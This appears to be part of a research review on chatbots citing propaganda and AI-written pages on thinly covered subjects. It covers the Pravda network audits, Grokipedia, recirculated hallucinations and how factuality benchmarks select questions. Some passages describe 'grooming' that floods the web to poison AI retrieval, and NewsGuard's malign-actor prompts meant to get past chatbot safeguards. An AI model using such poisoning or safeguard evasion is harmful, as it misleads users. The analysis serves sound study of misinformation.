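*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, is the most direct test of this. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) examined why chatbots sometimes cite the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. One theory is "grooming", in which the network floods the web with articles so that AI systems absorb them. The other is that chatbots cite the network only when there is a data void, meaning they find little else on the topic.

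On 22 April 2025 the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question in English, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Every question asked for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources with links.

Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), an earlier audit of the same network. Another three covered broad claims that major news outlets had debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. The researchers based the last five on details they had found only in Pravda stories.

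| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, widely debunked claims | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Specific claims from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Specific claims found only in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

Overall, 21 answers (5%) confirmed a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 used a Pravda link to support the claim. Most of the other 30 called the claim unverified or connected it to disinformation, but ten presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports".

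Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the citations better than grooming does, because a successful flood of articles should have affected the broad questions too. However, the 34 citations are weaker evidence than they seem, since repeated runs of the same chatbot rarely differed. All 34 came from five questions, 28 from Copilot and six from Grok-2. If those five questions had been drawn at random from the thirteen, they would have missed all three broad ones about one time in five.

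Two almost identical questions provide better evidence. No chatbot cited Pravda when the researchers asked whether US laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine, but Copilot cited it in all eight runs when they asked the same thing about Armenia. The Ukrainian claim is famous and journalists have debunked it many times, while the Armenian one has had much less attention. A very specific question about whether the CIA had built two dozen such laboratories in Ukraine also led to no Pravda citations. A search for that claim may still find articles that debunk the general one, so how widely a subject has been covered may matter more than how specific the question is.

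Scarcity doesn't fully explain when chatbots cite Pravda. Five of the ten specific questions led to no Pravda citations. Six of the citations were about a video of Ukrainian fighters burning an effigy of Donald Trump, which NewsGuard lists among "widely debunked narratives".

It also explains the citations better than it explains the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim, yet it never cited Pravda. Its answers to the same question differed between runs 17% of the time on average, compared with 3–4% for the other chatbots. This inconsistency looks more like guessing than reliance on a particular page.

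Alyukov and colleagues can't rule out invented answers but consider them unlikely, partly because different chatbots would rarely invent the same thing. This argument is weak for a yes-or-no question, which has only one possible wrong answer. Different models also often make the same mistakes.

The audit is about sparse coverage, not AI authorship, because the Pravda network was spreading propaganda that people had devised.

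### Why NewsGuard's figure was 33%

NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims 33% of the time. Its analysts tested each chatbot on 15 claims, using three prompts per claim, which produced 450 answers. Another 18% of the answers neither repeated nor refuted the claim, and 48% debunked it.

Much of the difference from the Harvard audit's 5% comes from the prompts. For each claim, NewsGuard used a neutral question, a leading one that assumed the claim was true, and one from a "malign actor" trying to generate misinformation, sometimes with instructions to get around the chatbot's safeguards. For example, it asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Ukraine's president had not banned Trump's social network, which was never available in the country, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Alyukov and colleagues asked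 "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which lets a chatbot answer no, and none of the 32 answers cited Pravda. They also included three questions on well-covered subjects, which lowered their average.

The audits also scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim "authoritatively or only with a caveat urging caution", while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They accuse NewsGuard of confusing answers that repeat a claim with answers that flag it as disinformation, but NewsGuard's published rules put an answer that classifies a claim as misinformation in the "debunk" category. The criticism applies better to answers that repeat a claim with a weaker warning.

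The two audits found roughly similar rates of chatbots citing the Pravda network. In NewsGuard's audit, 56 of the 450 answers (12%) linked to false Pravda stories, or about 16% excluding the two chatbots that don't cite sources. In the Harvard audit, 34 of the 320 answers to specific questions (11%) cited a Pravda site. Their results differ more on how often chatbots accept a false claim, which depends heavily on how the user asks and how the auditor scores answers with caveats.

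Publicity may also have helped the chatbots in the Harvard audit. About seven weeks earlier, NewsGuard had published its report and explained why several of the claims were false. The report could have filled some of the gaps it described, much as press coverage did for the invented hot-dog champion.

Checking citations can also miss a false claim's influence. When NewsGuard retested the chatbots in May 2025, some had stopped citing Pravda sites, but Sadeghi reports that they still repeated Russian claims and now cited other propaganda sites. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells data that AI companies can use to detect false claims, although this doesn't make its counts wrong.

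### An AI-written encyclopedia among ChatGPT's sources

In January 2026, the Guardian asked GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest flagship model, more than a dozen questions. The model cited Grokipedia nine times, according to Gizmodo's *LLM Brainrot Is Here*. Grokipedia is an encyclopedia of AI-generated articles that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025.

ChatGPT cited Grokipedia on relatively obscure subjects, such as political structures in Iran. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* mentions a question about the Iranian government's ties to the telecommunications company MTN-Irancell. Other questions concerned Sir Richard Evans, a British historian who gave expert evidence in a libel trial involving the Holocaust denier David Irving. ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia when asked about media bias against Trump, or about other subjects on which the site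 was known to be misleading.

Evans had already examined Grokipedia for the Guardian. According to EDMO, a European organisation that studies disinformation, he found that it gave chatroom comments the same status as serious scholarship. Its entry on Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, repeated falsehoods Speer had spread.

OpenAI told the Guardian that its model draws on "a broad range of publicly available sources and viewpoints", that it filters out links associated with severe harms, and that ChatGPT clearly shows its sources. The filters could explain why Grokipedia appeared only on obscure subjects, but so could a shortage of better pages, and the test can't show which is right. Evans is a prominent historian with many books, and plenty of human-written sources discuss him, so the shortage is not extreme in his case.

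Gizmodo also got ChatGPT to cite Grokipedia by asking similar questions, so the result was not a one-off. But citing Grokipedia isn't necessarily an error. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Technological University Dublin compared nearly 18,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia pages with their Grokipedia equivalents. Many were very similar, but a substantial subset differed markedly in style, sourcing and political leaning. Heavily edited pages tend to cover well-known subjects, so the comparison is weaker evidence about obscure ones.

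The reporter Charlie Savage found more serious problems in Grokipedia's entry about him. In *Fixing Grokipedia’s Fake News*, Savage (2026) recalls that the basic biography was accurate but that the entry also mentioned articles that don't exist and episodes that never happened. Grok, xAI's chatbot, later removed most of them. Savage could recognise the inventions because they were about his own life. A reader who saw them in a chatbot's answer would have found that much harder, especially alongside an accurate biography.

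#### How often chatbots cite Grokipedia

Law (2026), in *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, reported far more citations than the Guardian's nine. He used a database of AI answers belonging to Ahrefs, the search-marketing company he works for. By early March, it contained about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, or 70 times as many. But Wikipedia had 1,615 times as many page views, so AI systems cited Grokipedia far more, relative to its human readership, than they cited Wikipedia.

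Wikipedia's larger number of pages explains only part of its lead. Law's figures work out to about 0.5 citations per Grokipedia page and 6.7 per Wikipedia page. The marketing firm Profound estimated earlier in 2026 that Grokipedia received 0.01–0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations, according to Storyboard18, a marketing news site. Other studies estimate that AI-written material makes up from a tenth to more than two-fifths of ChatGPT's references, so Grokipedia accounts for a tiny part of that material.

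Grokipedia's influence may have been brief. Stan Ventures, a search-marketing agency, reports that mentions of it in Google's AI Overviews peaked on 10 January, and that AI citations fell as Google ranked its pages lower in February and March. The agency also reports that ChatGPT stopped citing Grokipedia before the end of March. Nobody appears to have checked this analysis independently. If it is right, the Guardian ran its test close to the peak.

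These totals do not separate obscure questions from popular ones, so they can't confirm the pattern the Guardian found. Grokipedia also had only about a fifth as many pages as Wikipedia in Law's count and, according to Gizmodo, adapted much of its text from Wikipedia, so it may rarely be the only encyclopedia with an article on a subject. A greater risk could be a false detail added to an otherwise familiar article, as happened to Savage.

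Such details are hard to find by comparing whole articles. Law scored 10,000 pairs of Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles on similarity of meaning and found that 83% were more alike than the average pair on unrelated subjects. Two articles about a footbridge could score as nearly identical even if one gave the date as 1911 and the other as 1923.

### Audits of recent news

Auditors can use recent events to test chatbots before reliable reports have accumulated. NewsGuard regularly does this with false claims currently in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the leading chatbots repeated such claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28% for January 2026.

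NewsGuard, quoted in Euronews (2025), attributed the August 2025 result partly to breaking news and data voids "where only the malign actors offer information". These rounds used leading and malign prompts, so the percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users get false answers. The claims also change from round to round, which makes it hard to tell whether chatbots have improved.

Chatbots did better in a gentler test in July 2026. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to question six chatbots about 15 false claims that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. They asked each chatbot one neutral and one leading question about each claim. On average, the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time.

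NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary search engines, which most audits leave out. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. In the strictest comparison, which counted answers as failures only if they did not challenge the claim at all, chatbots failed less often than search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than either, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the claims. A user who distrusts a chatbot may therefore do no better with a list of links, at least on this kind of question.

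Some of the chatbots' warnings were easy to miss. When NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point. Le Point had never published the claim, which came from a video that imitated the magazine's branding. Meta AI did not mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

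Chatbots gave different answers about a petition calling for the impeachment of Taiwan's president. Chinese sources had greatly exaggerated the number of people who signed it. NPR got a response from ChatGPT that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. In a separate test in Mandarin, NewsGuard found that Copilot repeated the false figure and cited AmigoNews, one of 13 fake news sites that French officials had identified.

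Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has tested some of the same chatbots. NPR reports that in a working paper he found more inaccurate answers where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were sparse. He and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles can greatly improve a model's answers once the articles are in its training data. These results are consistent with the Harvard audit.

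Audits of heavily covered events give mixed results, partly because they set different standards. The Reuters Institute's *Grok’s responses to questions on the German elections were mostly accurate* reports that finding for the 2025 vote, and also that the chatbot relied heavily on news media. By contrast, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. A long answer can get the result right and a minor detail wrong, so good coverage of an election doesn't guarantee that everything in the answer is well covered.

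The Harvard and NPR audits covered war and international politics. Neither included a question about a village, a local court or a road accident. Most auditors also choose claims that fact-checkers have already investigated, which excludes many of the facts with the fewest sources.

### How common the problem is for users

Alyukov and colleagues expect few people to encounter these falsehoods in ordinary use. Google made a similar point about NPR's test, calling its questions "rare" and unrepresentative. Grokipedia's low overall share of citations also supports this view.

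But the rate can be low across all questions and still be high for a few of them. In the Harvard audit, 8% of all answers cited Pravda, but Copilot cited it in 20 of its 40 answers to the questions based on Pravda stories. Suppose one question in fifty were about a subject with similarly poor coverage, and chatbots cited an unreliable page in a tenth of their answers to those questions. Those citations would appear in only one of every 500 answers overall, but people who asked about those subjects would have a one in ten chance of getting one.

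People who ask about obscure subjects would be the least able to notice an error. OpenAI reasonably points out that ChatGPT shows its sources, but a link to the only page on a subject doesn't help a reader who has nothing to compare it with. The links may not cover the whole answer either. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis that found the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Most of those claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated.

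Chatbots can sometimes find evidence that users would miss. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR about cases in which a chatbot found the only article debunking a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish. He also recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again, which he says usually improves the answer. A second look can work only when a reliable page exists online.

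The audits therefore support both views. Unreliable citations seem uncommon overall but more common on some poorly covered subjects, although the Harvard audit is too small to show by how much. Outsiders can't see how many people ask about those subjects, so Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots.

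## Documented cases of errors that spread without being planted

An error that nobody planted is harder to trace than a planted one, because somebody has to notice it and then work out where it came from, often after the original page has changed or disappeared. People have documented a few of these errors in enough detail to trace them. In two cases, an invented Google update and an invented paper attributed to the mathematician Claude Shannon, a second AI system repeated the error. For the others, the evidence shows only that the error reached a public page or that people read it and acted on it.

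### An update that Google never made

Ray came across the invented update by accident in September 2025, when she asked Perplexity for the latest news about search optimisation after a few days at a work summit in Austria. Perplexity described a "Perspective" core update that Google had supposedly just released, with an emphasis on "deeper expertise" and "completion of the user journey". She knew at once that this was wrong, because Google had not named its core updates for years, it already had a search feature called Perspectives, and many colleagues would have messaged her about a real update.

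Perplexity cited two articles, both on the blogs of marketing agencies. Ray concluded that AI had written them, but she does not mention any confirmation from the agencies. The update's name fits her conclusion, since Google had already used the name "Perspectives" and a model would typically generate a familiar name like that.

Ray's working theory is that one AI-written article invented the update and that sites that automatically rewrite other pages copied it. More sites then copied those, until the claim had enough citations to look established. Ray does not give publication dates for the pages, so she has not shown which one came first. There were no competing human-written reports because the update had not happened.

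Ray publicly corrected the claim almost immediately. Stan Ventures quotes her 26 September post on X, and Perplexity's chief executive tagged his head of search in the replies. More than six months later, her article, republished by Search Engine Journal on 15 April 2026, still reported that ChatGPT, AI Overviews and AI Mode (Google's conversational search) described the update as real. One answer claimed that it had "fundamentally shifted how search results are ranked".

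When Ray questioned a model further, its answers seemed to reflect that the update had never happened. Caulfield's advice to ask a chatbot to look at the evidence again would have helped here, but only a user who already had doubts would have asked. Ray believes that the false articles are now in training data. That is possible, but retrieval alone would explain the answers, since the pages were still online and newer pages referred to them.

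A blog post by an agency called Something Inc. has since misreported how the error began. It claims that Ray invented the "Perspectives" update herself, placed it in a handful of AI-generated posts and watched AI systems repeat it within 24 hours. This confuses the September error, which she discovered, with the pizza story she planted the following January. It is unclear whether a person or a model wrote the post. Readers will correctly learn that the update was fake but wrongly believe that it was a test. Ray is the only first-hand source on how she found the error, so the true account of the update's origin is thinly sourced, and it now competes with a false one.

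### A paper that Claude Shannon never wrote

In 2023 Daniel Griffin, an information science researcher, asked two chatbots to summarise "A Short History of Searching", a nonexistent 1948 paper by Claude Shannon. Both produced a summary. Shannon did publish a famous paper that year, the one that founded information theory. Boing Boing's *AI search chatbots output lies nonsense and hallucinations* (2023) explains that Griffin thought the request would draw especially poor answers from language models because it closely resembled text they had trained on.

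Griffin posted the answers on his blog in July as examples of chatbot errors. According to TechSpot's *AI hallucinations and can influence search results and other AI*, he added a disclaimer that the information was untrue, partly to discourage automated systems from indexing it. Wired reported in October that Microsoft's Bing had nevertheless presented the paper as real. TechSpot adds that Google's Bard chatbot had too.

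This is the clearest documented example of a recirculated error, because there is no doubt that chatbots wrote the false text. A person published it, and another company's system used it as a source. Griffin had tried to prevent search engines from repeating the summaries, and was not testing whether one would.

The case also shows that a thinly sourced fact can concern a famous person. People have written a great deal about Shannon, but nobody had reason to write about a paper that didn't exist. A search for its exact title would favour the page that quoted it, Griffin's, over the many accurate pages about Shannon's real work, which didn't contain the words in the question.

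Griffin's page was also accurate as a whole, because it told readers that two chatbots had made something up. A system that extracted only the quoted summaries would lose that context, just as search pages in 2017 cut the attribution from Newsweek's headline about Sutherland Springs. Researchers who want to expose a chatbot's error usually have to quote it, and on an obscure subject this can create the first page that contains the error.

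The systems of 2023 were much weaker than current ones, so the case is better evidence of how an error can spread than of how often this happens now. Bing also had a harder task than the systems that identified the hot-dog ranking as a hoax in 2026, because those systems could draw on several news articles, while Bing had one blog post and needed to interpret it correctly.

### Wikipedia in small languages

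An invented update or paper is a single false claim, but in a language with few writers, machine translation can produce errors in thousands of sentences. These errors can be about the language itself as well as the subject of the article.

When Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia about five years ago, he began by deleting almost everything in it. He thought the edition could survive only if the existing text was removed, according to a September 2025 MIT Technology Review report quoted by Pam (2025) in *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. Volunteers who worked on Wikipedia in four African languages told the magazine that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations.

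Volunteers made these estimates without counting a random sample, and an uncorrected translation may also be accurate. Even so, the range is well above Visokay and colleagues' 17% average for AI text on pages without English. That average could easily include a few languages in which machine-written text is the norm.

#### The closing of the Greenlandic edition

Despite Wehr's deletions, a member of the Language Committee, which oversees the opening and closing of Wikipedia's language editions, accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic edition on 12 September 2025. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* gives the reasons. About 60,000 people speak the language, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and most articles were short or unintelligible. Some of the text came from experimental translation programs and newer tools such as Google Translate, and it was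 often "nonsense that could misrepresent the language".

Besides machine translation, the committee member cited the lack of a working community and an apparently negative attitude towards the project in Greenland as reasons. An edition with many fluent editors can repair bad translations, but this one had a single active administrator to find and delete them.

The "doom spiral" in the magazine's headline is a version of the training route. Developers train language models and translation systems on Wikipedia, and in a language with little other text online, a small Wikipedia edition may supply much of the training text. If a translation program uses the wrong word and people publish the result, the next program may learn the same mistake.

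A translation program can make the same mistake every time a certain word occurs, so the mistake may appear in hundreds of articles. A model can learn a repeated error like this more easily than a single wrong date for a footbridge. Speakers of the language would notice the mistake, but few of them were reading or editing the encyclopedia.

The committee's decision documents only the first half of this loop, in which machines filled the edition with bad text. It does not trace any particular mistake from an article into a later translation system. That second half is a reasonable inference from how developers train these systems, and a researcher could test it by checking whether mistranslations common in the old articles also appear in newer systems' output.

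Closing the Greenlandic edition stopped new articles from adding to the problem, but it could not remove copies that crawlers had already collected. The committee moved the remaining articles to the Incubator, a site for language editions not yet ready to stand alone, where Greenlandic speakers could use them to start again.

#### Translations with the wrong sources

Larger Wikipedia editions have had trouble with AI translation too. The Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit, pays people to translate articles and has them use language models for most of the work. In March 2026, 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reported that editors had found errors the models had introduced. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family, a French noble house, cited a specific page of a book for the family's origin, but Wikipedia editor Ilyas Lebleu checked the page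 and found no mention of the family.

Lebleu then checked the first few translations on a list, to avoid relying on examples that people had picked because they were bad. Several contained errors. Some cited a different source from the original or included new sentences without a source, and an article on the French Senate election of 1879 had new paragraphs whose references were about something else. The check was too small to give an error rate, but it shows that these errors could be found without a long search.

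A model translating an article is given the original text and doesn't need to guess, so these errors suggest that a human-written original doesn't guarantee an accurate AI-written version. They are also hard to spot because a precise page reference makes a sentence look checked. A reader would need the cited book to find the error, and there may be only one book about a minor noble family.

OKA's working conditions leave limited time for such checks. A job advertisement offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected 5 to 20 articles a week, depending on length, which allows two to eight hours per article for someone working the full 40 hours. Jonathan Zimmermann, OKA's founder, told 404 Media that the organisation pays by the hour, sets no fixed quota and requires translators to check their text against the cited sources. He said some of the worst cases came from people who had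 produced unusually large amounts in little time.

OKA has since added a step in which a second language model compares the finished translation with the original. Zimmermann called this a complement to human review and found the early results encouraging. The comparison should catch an added sentence or a swapped reference, but not an error already in the original article, since a faithful translation would repeat it.

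No report shows that another AI system picked up these errors. The La Bourdonnaye article was still a draft, and editors stopped at least some of the errors early because they could read the sources and were willing to look them up.

#### What Wikipedia changed

Editors agreed that any OKA translator who receives four justified warnings within six months about text that the sources don't support will be blocked without another warning after one more example. Editors may then delete that person's contributions unless an established editor takes responsibility for them. The rule spares volunteers some of the work of disproving each doubtful sentence separately.

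English Wikipedia had already begun to restrict AI text more generally. Since August 2025, its editors have been able to nominate suspected AI-generated articles for fast deletion. In March 2026, they banned using language models to write or rewrite articles, except to correct one's own prose or to translate from another language's Wikipedia. The translation exception allows the kind of work that produced OKA's errors, so those translations still depend on people checking them.

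In September 2026, English Wikipedia introduced a filter for references that may have come from an AI system, and a warning that appears when someone pastes text containing a chatbot's hidden metadata. The other language editions were due to get the warning on 8 October. The warning may help small editions, but it detects only the traces that chatbots leave in copied text, so someone who knows the language still has to catch bad translations that lack those traces.

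### The hot springs at Weldborough

In July 2025, the Australian travel company Tasmania Tours published a list on its website of the seven best hot springs in Tasmania for 2026. The list included Weldborough Hot Springs, described as a "peaceful escape" in the forests of the island's north-east. Saueurs (2026) reports in *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* that Weldborough, a former tin-mining village near the freezing Weld River, has never had hot springs.

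The evidence for AI authorship is good in this case. The owner, Scott Hennessy, told the Australian Broadcasting Corporation that an outside marketing firm had used AI to write the article and that "our AI has messed up completely". He normally reviewed posts before publication, but this one went online by mistake while he was abroad. He also said that a small company has to keep its website fresh to compete with larger ones.

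*AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs* (Ralphs, 2026) reports that a village pub began getting calls about the springs in September. The pub's owner, Kristy Probert, was soon getting about five calls a day, and two or three people a day came in person. A group of 24 drivers from the mainland made a detour to look for the springs.

Anyone in Weldborough could have corrected the claim, but people don't usually publish pages about things their village lacks, so a web search could find the false claim and nothing that contradicted it. The same is true of many invented places. Accurate information about a real spring accumulates as people visit it, but people have little reason to write that a spring doesn't exist until someone claims that it does.

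The error also reached more people than the village's obscurity would suggest. Hardly anyone would have searched for hot springs in Weldborough before the article appeared, but many people may search for them in Tasmania. The list included the real Hastings Caves and Thermal Springs, which made the invented entry easier to believe. A model asked for seven hot springs also tends to list seven, even if the island has fewer.

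Neither Saueurs nor Ralphs mentions a chatbot that repeated the claim. The visitors may all have read the company's page, or another site that copied it. Weldborough is therefore a case where an AI-written page was the main evidence on a subject, but there is no proof that the error recirculated. Tasmania Tours had deleted the article by January 2026, about six months after it appeared, and by then news sites had published pages explaining that the springs don't exist.

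Other travel mistakes are harder to trace. Saueurs describes two tourists in Peru who had paid about €140 to reach a remote road on the way to a "Sacred Canyon of Humantay" when a local guide overheard them and told them no such place existed. The name may have come directly from a chatbot or from a page somebody else had published. Another pair of travellers used ChatGPT to plan a sunset walk in Japan and became stranded on a mountain after dark because it gave them the wrong hours for the ropeway down. The ropeway's operator would have known the correct hours, so the problem was finding the right source, not scarcity in the strict sense.

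Anne Hardy, who researches tourism at Southern Cross University, told CNN that studies suggest 90% of AI-generated itineraries contain mistakes. The error rate for any single detail is lower. For example, if an itinerary has 20 details and each is right 89% of the time, about 90% of itineraries will contain at least one mistake. Even one mistake can be dangerous on the remote Tasmanian walks she mentions, which have no services or mobile signal.

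### Errors that reach people without a false page

An error about a technical detail can affect people before anyone publishes it. According to the programmer Willison (2025), Adrian Holovaty, who runs the online sheet music service Soundslice, noticed more and more users trying to do something the service did not support. ChatGPT's answers had wrongly described it as supported. The company eventually added the feature, which made the claim true.

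Whether a small product has a particular feature is a typical niche technical detail. The company knows the answer, but its website describes the features the product has and seldom lists those it lacks. A chatbot that guesses from similar products can easily produce a plausible feature that nothing on the website directly contradicts. Holovaty could see the error because it changed how people used his own service. If the feature had belonged to an old industrial controller whose maker had gone out of business, nobody would have been able to notice the error that way.

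Most companies can't correct a false claim by making it true. Anna Mae's Bakery, in a village of a few hundred people, had to tell customers that it was not closing on 31 July after an AI Overview said it was, according to PPC Land's *Google AI Overview forces Anna Mae's Bakery to deny fake July 31*. It is unclear whether the system invented the date, misread a notice or repeated someone else's mistake, and only the last would involve an earlier false page. The bakery, like Soundslice, was the best possible source about itself, but customers still saw the error first.

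### Why these cases give no error rate

A handful of cases can't show how common recirculated errors are. To calculate a rate, a researcher would need to count both the wrong and the right AI-written pages on thinly sourced facts. Newspapers report on an AI-written page that invents a hot spring, but they have no reason to report on one that correctly describes a real spring. The study of bridges in a county archive would avoid this problem because its researchers would choose the facts before looking for errors.

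The cases are also a biased sample of the errors, because a case becomes known only if somebody notices the mistake and makes it public. Suppose AI-written pages contain 1,000 errors on subjects that specialists follow closely and 20,000 on subjects that nobody follows. If people report 5% of the first group and one in 10,000 of the second, the public will hear of 50 errors on the closely followed subjects and two on the others. Judging by the reports, errors would seem 25 times as common on the closely followed subjects, when they were actually 20 times as common on the others. These numbers are invented, but people very likely do check some subjects much more closely than others.

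Nearly everyone who caught an error in these cases had unusual knowledge of the subject. Ray follows Google's updates for a living, Griffin had collected the false summaries himself, and Probert owns a pub near the supposed springs. The people who caught the translation errors could read the language or obtain the book. No such person is available for the least-checked subjects, so the errors that would matter most for this question are the least likely to be reported.

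Known cases also involve invented things more often than wrong details, which are harder to notice. A tourist who drives to a hot spring and finds a cold river will know the information was wrong, but someone who reads that a footbridge opened in 1923 can walk across it without any sign that it opened in 1911. Wrong dates, names and quantities may be much more common than the documented cases suggest, although these cases cannot show by how much.

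| Case | First known false page | Human sources available | Who repeated it | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Perspectives" update | Two agency blogs, AI-written in Ray's judgment | None reported an update | Perplexity, ChatGPT, AI Overviews and AI Mode | Ray's post in September 2025; chatbots still repeated the claim months later |
| Shannon's "A Short History of Searching" | Griffin's blog post, which quoted two chatbots | Many about Shannon, none about this paper | Bing and, according to TechSpot, Bard | Griffin's disclaimer, present on the page, did not prevent the error |
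| Greenlandic Wikipedia | Many machine-translated articles, with no known first page | About 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic contributors | No traced example | An administrator deleted bad articles; the Language Committee closed the edition in September 2025 |
| OKA's translations | AI-translated Wikipedia drafts and articles | The original articles and the works they cited | No known AI system | Editors checked sources and restricted the translators |
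| Weldborough Hot Springs | Tasmania Tours' article of July 2025, AI-written according to the owner | Residents, but no known page denying the claim | Tourists acted on it; no known AI system repeated it | The company had deleted the article by January 2026 |
| Soundslice's missing feature | None known; ChatGPT told users directly | The company | Users acted on it | The company added the feature |

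## Why average factuality scores miss the effect

A factuality benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, which researchers use to score how often a model is right. Unlike a collection of individual cases, it produces an error rate. The best models score much higher than they did in 2024, and a reader could reasonably take this as a sign that recirculated errors are not a growing problem.

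Average factuality scores are weak evidence about this effect because benchmark makers leave out most of the facts that AI-written errors would affect, and accuracy alone doesn't show where an answer came from. In their survey of rare facts, Badhe and colleagues argue more generally that common ways of evaluating models obscure how they behave on rare knowledge.

### How the main benchmarks choose their questions

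OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024, and it quickly became a standard test. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built it. A paid annotator wrote a short question with one indisputable answer and linked to a page that supported it. A second annotator answered the question independently. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the annotators' sources came from at least two different web domains. The answer also had to be available by the end of 2023 and unlikely to change. To keep the test hard, the first annotator discarded any question that four OpenAI models all answered correctly.

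Google researchers Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later reduced these 4,326 questions to 1,000 in *SimpleQA Verified*. They report removing near-duplicates, questions whose sources conflicted and questions that were easy for leading models, and correcting some of the answers.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's FACTS suite, which combines four tests. In FACTS Parametric, models answer 2,104 questions from memory. The researchers began with questions that interested many users, chose those on the least common topics, and kept only the ones that five open models all got wrong. Three people checked each answer, which also had to appear on Wikipedia. In FACTS Search, models answer 1,884 questions, all using the same search tool. Three people had to agree that each answer was correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years. The other two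 tests cover questions about images and answers based on a supplied document.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses an AI agent to write the questions for its AA-Omniscience benchmark. The agent works from authoritative publications such as official documentation, and each question must have one short, unambiguous answer (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Models can't search, and they are told to decline if they aren't confident.

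| Benchmark | Questions | Search allowed | Highest accuracy | Model and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | No | 42.7% | o1-preview, November 2024 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 | No | 55.3% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, September 2025 |
| FACTS Parametric | 2,104 | No | 76.4% | Gemini 3 Pro, December 2025 |
| FACTS Search | 1,884 | Yes | 83.8% | Gemini 3 Pro, December 2025 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 6,000 before the revision | No | 68% | Claude Fable 5.1, October 2026 |

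Most of these figures come from each benchmark's launch, and newer models have since replaced the ones that led. Scores on AA-Omniscience, for example, have changed quickly. Its main measure is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. At its launch in November 2025, the best of 36 models scored 4.8 and only three scored above zero. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. The company then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Gemini 4 Carbon leads on the revised set with 54, according to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

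### Facts that never become questions

A question about the footbridge's date could enter SimpleQA only if an annotator could link to pages on two different domains that give the date. If the date is only in the county archive, there is no page to link to. If one historian has put it online, there is only one domain. If two historians have put it on separate sites, the question could pass even without other sources.

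Once AI-written pages give the wrong date for the footbridge, the two annotators may find different answers, and OpenAI would then discard the question. Requiring the annotators to agree therefore tends to exclude the question just when the error starts to spread.

Later benchmarks are stricter about disagreement. Haas and colleagues checked their remaining 1,218 questions for conflicting sources and removed 145 of them (12%). FACTS Parametric's checkers mark an answer as inaccurate if reliable sources contradict it, if they find no support online, or if the topic is disputed. They then discard the question unless a simple correction fixes it. These checks are a sensible way to make the answer key reliable, but they also remove facts with few or conflicting sources, where recirculated errors should be most common.

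Some of the other filters have a similar effect. Haas and colleagues removed 809 questions because their sources included publishers that restrict how AI companies use their sites. They say the answers to SimpleQA's niche questions might be on very few websites, so the removed questions probably included some about facts with few sources. SimpleQA also had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, which are much like questions about when footbridges opened. The researchers treated these as repetitive, so they kept one about Tipacoque but dropped others, including those about Motavita and Turbo.

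AA-Omniscience is less restrictive because a fact in an official manual can qualify even if no other website repeats it. It may therefore include niche technical details that the other benchmarks leave out. Each question must still have a clear answer in an authoritative publication, so the benchmark would exclude a village event that only a local blog had described.

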